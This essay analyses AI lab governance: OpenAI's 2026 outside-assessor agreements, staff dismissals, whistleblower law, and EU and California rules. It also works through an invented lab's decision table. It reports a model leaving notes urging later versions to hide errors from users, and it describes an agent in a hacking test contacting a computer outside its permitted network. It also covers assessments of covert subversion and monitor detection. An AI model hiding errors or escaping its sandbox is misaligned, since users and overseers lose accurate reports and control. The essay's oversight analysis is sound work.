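In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says it had supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. The new agreements also cover training and internal use.

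| Assessor | Subject | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, records, monitoring systems and staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI uses after training | Selected models, tests, results, safety case documents and staff |
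| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo's assessment is the most clearly defined. Six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that staff could detect the reasoning behind it. There is already evidence of this risk. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving notes advising later versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

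OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance on the models and periods that Apollo may examine. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that any follow-up involving confidential information must go through OpenAI.

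The choice of models alone could decide what assessors find. Suppose a lab has 20 internal models, three of which have a serious fault, and the assessors may examine five. If they pick at random, they have about a 60% chance of including at least one of the three:

1 − (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 60%

If the lab's staff pick the five they understand best, the chance could be much lower, even if nobody means to hide anything.

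Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how this weakens its conclusions. Apollo may use employees' interview statements only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can verify them independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers will know that evidence is missing, but they may not be able to judge how much it matters.

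METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. The two organisations were still negotiating the scope of a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to study, among other things, how test results influence release decisions. That study would come closer to an audit of OpenAI's governance than anything in the first round.

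Goodfire's job looks more like technical help than an inspection. Its specialists in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, will help OpenAI monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but will publish some. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. The projects are brief, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Internal auditors could do that check.

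Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticised the arrangement, because OpenAI has a say in who conducts many of the assessments and decides which staff the assessors meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the agreements support much of its criticism. The article also noted that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. Wider access wouldn't solve this problem, because assessors also need enough people and time to read what a lab gives them.

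OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the Associated Press. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and not enforceable in court. OpenAI could therefore give assessors less access than Altman promised and still comply with the accord as it interprets it.

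The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading labs, holds that outside assessments should supplement internal safety work, not replace it. Employees know the systems better, while outsiders bring fresh methods and more independence. This position is reasonable, but how independent the outsiders are depends partly on who chooses them.

### What changed when firms stopped choosing their auditors

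Some of the best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator. Under the existing system, each factory hired and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system:

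1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings tended to cluster just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

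Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The reduction was modest, but better information did lead to less harm. The regulator could punish serious violations, so an honest report had consequences for a factory.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the choice of auditor, the source of the fee or the repeat measurements. It also concerned a quantity that a second engineer could measure with the same equipment. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would work against its developers, so an AI assessor could write a flattering report without stating anything false.

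OpenAI's assessors also differ from the Gujarat auditors in what they stand to lose. METR and Redwood Research's investigators accepted no fee for their work on the Hugging Face attack, and a research organisation that misled the public would damage its reputation. But assessors also need access to labs. If a critical report makes a lab less likely to invite them back, they have a reason to soften it even if the lab doesn't pay them.

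Labs could copy much of the Gujarat system by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign assessors from an approved list. A second organisation could repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can study subversion or a model's internals, and some of them have worked closely with a particular lab. The independent body could still set the scope of each assessment, so that a lab's staff did not choose which models an assessor examined.

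### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside assessors also depend on employees who can explain what the records mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager.

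OpenAI said that three dismissed employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October, the three published a letter denying misconduct in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, and that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

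Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting work and had later asked the IT department to remove that access, but it had not.

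OpenAI denied punishing them for raising concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns." KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

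OpenAI has not published the specific violations, possibly for legal or privacy reasons, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The phrase "went beyond" suggests that some of the alleged mishandling concerned the outside group, which would fit part of Korbak's account. Even if all three broke the rules, an employee who saw the company fire METR's contact without a public explanation would have good reason to say less to the next assessor. When OpenAI announced its new agreements six weeks later, all three former employees criticised the terms for making it easy to hide information.

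### Written authority for the person who talks to assessors

A liaison's job is to give outsiders information that other employees must keep secret. A message to METR could be part of her duties or a reason to dismiss her, depending on what the company has authorised. If she has only a manager's spoken approval, she is at risk if the manager leaves or remembers the conversation differently. She also has to guess whether borderline requests are allowed, and refusing them is safest for her career.

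A lab could remove much of this uncertainty by writing down:

- what the liaison may share without asking, such as test logs from the agreed period
- who decides borderline requests, and how quickly
- what happens if nobody decides in time
- where the lab keeps a record of each request and answer
- who outside her chain of command must review any plan to discipline her over this work

A complete record and a review by the board's safety committee would have helped in October, whichever side was right. With the record, OpenAI could have identified the messages that broke its rules, or Korbak could have shown that he had permission for them. The review would have given staff some assurance that research executives had not punished a colleague for embarrassing them. The committee could say whether it agreed with the dismissal without publishing the details.

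The authority should also set limits, because without them a liaison could give away a competitor's confidential data or instructions for an attack and claim she was helping a safety assessment. OpenAI is entitled to protect such information and to dismiss an employee who knowingly leaks it.

### Channels and laws for whistleblowers

Employees who discover a danger that no assessor has asked about need a way to report it without going through their manager, and protection from retaliation. OpenAI once made such reports harder with contracts that required former employees to stay silent and let the company cancel stock options it had already granted. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman said the company removed those clauses in May 2024 so that staff could feel comfortable raising concerns.

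California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the act. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must tell them each month the status of their report. They must also share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses.

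This could give a board the information that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. It also strengthens an employee's position in court. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The protection has gaps that matter for people in Korbak's position. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who found a problem by accident might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with similar duties who can investigate or correct the problem. An outside assessor such as METR is none of these, so the act doesn't clearly protect employees who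 report concerns to one.

Many useful conversations with assessors also fall below the act's threshold. An employee who explains that a monitor often fails, or that a test is too easy, may have no reason to believe that a catastrophe is likely. She needs permission to talk before anything has gone badly wrong, but a whistleblower law usually helps only after the company has punished her. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. This protection applies to people outside the safety team, but an employee must still connect her concern to a breach of the law.

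## A complete division of roles, worked through one model

When an auditor or a worried employee reports a fault, everyone should already know who at the lab has to correct it. Banks, airlines and many other companies use the three lines model to assign such responsibilities.

### The three lines model at an AI lab

In a lab, the managers of research and product would form the first line. They choose what to build, so they also have to find out what could go wrong and prevent it. A research lead would be responsible for the risks of her own project, and the chief scientist for those of all research. Risk, legal and compliance staff would form the second line. They advise managers on matters such as how to test for a dangerous ability, and challenge precautions that look too weak. Internal auditors would form the third line, checking both groups and reporting to the board.

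Some staff are hard to place. Lawyers belong with the managers if they have to make a product comply with the law, and with the risk staff if they only write legal opinions. Alignment researchers help build the model and seldom think of themselves as risk managers, so a lab that relies on them to challenge the training team may have nobody doing it.

The model's main benefit should be that it shows where ownership is unclear. A lab that has to name an owner for every risk will notice some of the gaps while making the list. Auditors can look for the remaining gaps, and for precautions that don't work in practice, and report what they find to the directors.

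Critics reply that the model can give false reassurance, because each group may relax knowing that two others are also responsible. Risk staff often see only what managers choose to show them, and may lack the skill to challenge an expert. They may also work so closely with the people chasing profits that they adopt the same attitude to risk.

Extra layers also cost money and can duplicate work. A risk analyst might repeat a test the training team has already run, and an auditor might then ask both for the same records. Supporters argue that clear roles should reduce this. Where a danger could kill thousands of people, a lab should probably tolerate some repeated work, since a gap in oversight would be much worse.

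There is little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% reported that their organisations used it, but nobody seems to have published a good study of whether it reduces harm. A small study of internal audit alone, at multinational companies in Germany, found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. Risk may have fallen more in the audited units, or the audits may only have made their managers feel safer.

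### What the EU and California require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility in a similar way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, requires companies that sign to assign four responsibilities. It also describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be good enough.

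| Responsibility | What it involves | Holder in a large company | Holder in a small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces severe risks | A board committee or other independent body | One board member |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research and product, and managers below them | The same |
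| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product | At least one executive |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the precautions are adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | The board, through periodic reviews |

The chapter therefore leaves responsibility for risks with the people who create them and puts a different executive in charge of monitoring. If OpenAI relied on this arrangement, it could make Mia Glaese an owner of risks, but someone else would have to monitor them because her job covers research as well as safety. Signatories must also give everyone with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and compute.

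Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date the underlying rules took effect and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The experts who led drafting of the chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to follow what was happening at the frontier.

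California's law is much less specific. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a large developer must publish a framework that describes its "internal governance practices". The section does not list any roles, so a company could comply without a risk officer or an internal auditor. The company must also explain in the framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, but it does not have to identify who decides whether to proceed.

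The law obliges a company to follow whatever framework it writes. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company writes that its risk officer can stop a release and the chief executive then ignores her, the company may have broken the law. A company that writes "appropriate leaders will review the evidence" has promised almost nothing and risks little. The penalty therefore makes a precise framework more useful to the public, but it also gives companies a reason to stay vague.

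### How far companies name the owners of risks

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates the risk management of AI companies, measured this vagueness in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers it moderately well, and 100% means it could hardly do better. One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

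One criterion was whether a company had clearly defined an owner for every key risk. The table compares scores on this criterion with scores on three related ones.

| Company | Risk owners | Rules for go/no-go decisions | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
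| xAI | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |

Across all 12 companies, the median score was 10% for risk owners and 62.5% for go/no-go rules. Most of the companies explain how they will decide whether a model can proceed, but few say who must control a particular danger before and after that decision. Microsoft scored highest because it gives designated senior executives authority over risks. Anthropic lost marks because its framework did not specify whether the Responsible Scaling Officer owned all AI risks or only advised on them.

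The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice. OpenAI, for example, now has a separate leader for each of its main risk areas, which comes closer to naming owners than its score of 10% suggests. SaferAI had a possible conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies in the study, but it gave G42 0% for risk owners.

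Some of the frameworks have changed since SaferAI scored them. It scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the other companies' versions in force in November 2025: OpenAI's from April, Meta's from July, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's from September. By July 2026, all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). OpenAI had added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. The index found that the five companies' frameworks still sometimes lacked "clear decision authority", so the changes had not fully solved the problem SaferAI measured.

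### An invented lab with one model

The next table shows how an invented lab could assign its main decisions. The lab has about 2,000 staff and is training one model, which it hopes to sell.

The lab's risk officer runs neither research nor product and can go directly to the board's safety committee. The evaluation lead reports to her. The duty officer is whichever platform engineer is on call.

| Decision | Who proposes it | Who decides | Who can stop it | Who must know |
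|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the research plan | Research team leads | Head of research | Chief executive | Compute owner, risk officer |
| Grant compute for the quarter | Heads of research and product, evaluation lead | Compute owner | Risk officer, if evaluation would lose its reserved chips | Every team that asked |
| Start the pre-training run | Training lead | Head of research | Head of platform, risk officer | Chief executive, evaluation lead |
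| Choose the release tests | Evaluation staff | Evaluation lead | Risk officer, if a serious danger has no test | Head of product |
| Test the model without its safeguards | Evaluation lead | Head of platform | Duty officer, risk officer | Any outside firm involved |
| Use the model inside the lab | Training lead | Head of platform | Duty officer, risk officer | Staff who will use it |
| Stop a run | Anyone, or an automatic monitor | Duty officer | Nobody | Head of platform, risk officer, team that started the run |
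| Restart a stopped run | Team that started it | Head of platform | Risk officer | Duty officer |
| Publish test scores | Head of product | Evaluation lead | Risk officer, if details would help an attacker | Training lead |
| Release the model | Head of product | Chief executive | Risk officer, board safety committee | Evaluation lead, internal auditor |
| Withdraw the model | Anyone | Head of product or risk officer, each alone | Board safety committee | Chief executive, customers |

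Two rules apply to the whole table. If the risk officer stops something, it stays stopped until she lifts the order or the board's safety committee overrules her. If nobody has decided by the deadline, the model does not proceed.

Whoever decides to go ahead also owns the risk. The head of platform, for example, answers for what happens when a model runs without its safeguards. The risk officer can halt work but never approves it, so she does not have to defend her own decision. Her power to halt work goes beyond the EU chapter, which only requires an executive in her position to support and monitor.

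The risk officer can stop eight of the 11 decisions. With so many to review, she may approve some on trust, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. She will need deputies, and she should save her own time for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a release.

### A launch date that comes too soon

Suppose the head of product has announced that the model will launch on 1 June. Training finishes late, leaving only nine working days. The evaluation lead needs 15 days, five to run her tests and ten to read the logs and investigate surprises. The head of product offers to double her chips. That would cut the testing to two and a half days, but she would still need 12.5 in total, because people have to read the logs and more chips won't make them faster. He then asks her to drop the slowest tests.

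According to the table, she chooses the tests and he cannot shorten the list. He can ask the chief executive to launch before she has finished. If the chief executive agrees, the risk officer can still stop the release, and only the board's safety committee can overrule that decision.

If the lab has signed the EU code, the committee's choices are limited too. A signatory has to complete a full assessment of severe risks before it puts a model on the market. It may send the AI Office its final report up to 15 business days after launch if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version.

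The lab could still launch on 1 June without breaking any of these rules. The evaluation lead might decide, after several tense meetings, that nine days are enough after all. The risk officer might agree because she wants to save her influence for a bigger dispute than a six-day delay. No table can define "enough testing" for a new model, so the result depends on whether these two people are willing to disappoint their colleagues by delaying the launch.

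The lab can make it harder for the evaluation lead to quietly accept too little time. Before training ends, when nobody knows whether the results will be inconvenient, she could write down how much time she needs. If she later accepted less, she would have to explain what had changed. EU signatories must also tell the AI Office what access and resources their internal evaluators had, which gives the regulator a chance to notice a rushed assessment.

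The dispute also shows that the table needs a row for launch dates. The head of product announced the date without anyone's agreement, and that announcement caused most of the pressure. In the new row, the head of product should propose a date, the chief executive should decide, and the evaluation lead should be able to block the announcement if the date leaves too little time for her tests. A lab will probably find other missing decisions only by working through disputes like this one.

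### An alarm at night

At 2.10 on a Monday morning, a monitor reports that an agent in a hacking test has contacted a computer outside its permitted network. The team that started the test is asleep, so the duty officer has to decide what to do. Stopping the run would waste two days of work, worth about $50,000.

He can stop the run without permission. It can restart only if the team asks and the head of platform agrees.

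The duty officer should stop the run even if the alarm is probably false. If an escape would cause $10 million in damage, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real escape exceeds

$50,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.5%

If one alarm in 50 is real, he should stop the run at every alarm. But 49 out of 50 stops would then be for false alarms, and after a few weeks of apologising to researchers he might start to hesitate. His manager can help by treating these stops as correct work and by improving the monitor instead of criticising him.

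Several other steps depend on people. As at OpenAI, the duty officer has to recognise that this is more than the hacking expected in a hacking test, and find every running copy of the model. In the morning, the head of platform may want the cluster in use again and approve a restart before anyone understands the escape. The risk officer can stop him, but only if she has read her messages. With three parties warned, it may also be nobody's job to investigate. The lab could avoid this by requiring the head of platform to write down what happened before he approves a restart.

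The lab may also have to tell the authorities, who are not included in the table. Under the EU chapter, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the agent attacked another company and the duty officer recognised this on Monday, the report would be due on Saturday. The deadline is two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

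California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the act's definition, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an escape that physically hurt nobody and caused no catastrophe would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get round controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it would not count. The same attack could therefore require a report to the EU and none to California. The risk officer should have a lawyer on call, because a duty officer can't be expected to work this out at night.

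### The same decisions in a lab of 50

The invented lab needs 11 roles, counting the board's safety committee as one. A lab of 50 people could fill them with four senior staff, one outside director and engineers working in rotation.

| Person | Roles in the large lab | What the lab loses |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Chief executive, head of product, compute owner | Nobody senior argues with her over launches or chips |
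| Research lead | Head of research, training lead | Nobody else reviews the plan for the training run |
| Platform lead | Head of platform, and duty officer in turn with other engineers | He may have to judge his own response to an alarm |
| Safety lead | Evaluation lead, risk officer | She judges whether her own tests are good enough |
| Outside director | Board safety committee, internal auditor | He sees the lab only a few days a year |

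Most of these losses are tolerable. People in a small lab talk to one another every day, so the research lead will probably hear objections to his plan without a formal review. The outside director can hire a firm to audit the lab. Combining the roles of evaluation lead and risk officer may even help, since the person who can stop a release will then have read the logs herself.

The law requires less of a small lab. California requires developers to publish a framework only if their annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. A smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must still report critical safety incidents. The EU's version for small companies requires at least one executive to monitor risks but does not repeat the rule barring that executive from running research or product.

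A small lab should keep to that rule anyway. The last two roles it should combine are deciding on a release, which is the chief executive's job here, and being able to stop it. The chief executive already proposes the release as head of product and supplies the chips for it. If she were also the risk officer, she could take a model from proposal to launch without having to persuade anyone, and nobody would be left to bring a dispute to the outside director.

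If a trainer designs a test badly, an outside assessor can repeat it, and a separate risk officer can insist on that. But an assessor can't stop a release, so the lab can't as easily hire an outside replacement for the person who can. Some people would still keep the trainer and the evaluator apart the longest, because every later decision depends on honest test results. That argument is serious, particularly for a lab that can't afford outside tests.

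Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes a similar view of risk officers. Its guidance in *SYSC 21* (2024) recommends that a chief risk officer be "fully independent" of a firm's business units and accountable to its governing body. FCA (2025) adds that the guidance is relevant to some smaller firms because of their risk profile or complexity. By the same reasoning, a 50-person lab with a model that can break into hospitals' computer systems would be a good candidate for an independent risk officer.

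Separate titles won't be enough if the chief executive can dismiss the safety lead and launch a few days later. The outside director should have to approve the safety lead's dismissal and pay, and she should be able to call him without anyone's permission. The lab also has to plan for her absences. If the chief executive stands in for her during five weeks of holiday, one person holds both roles for about 10% of the year. The lab can delay any release until she returns, or give the outside director the power to stop it while she is away.
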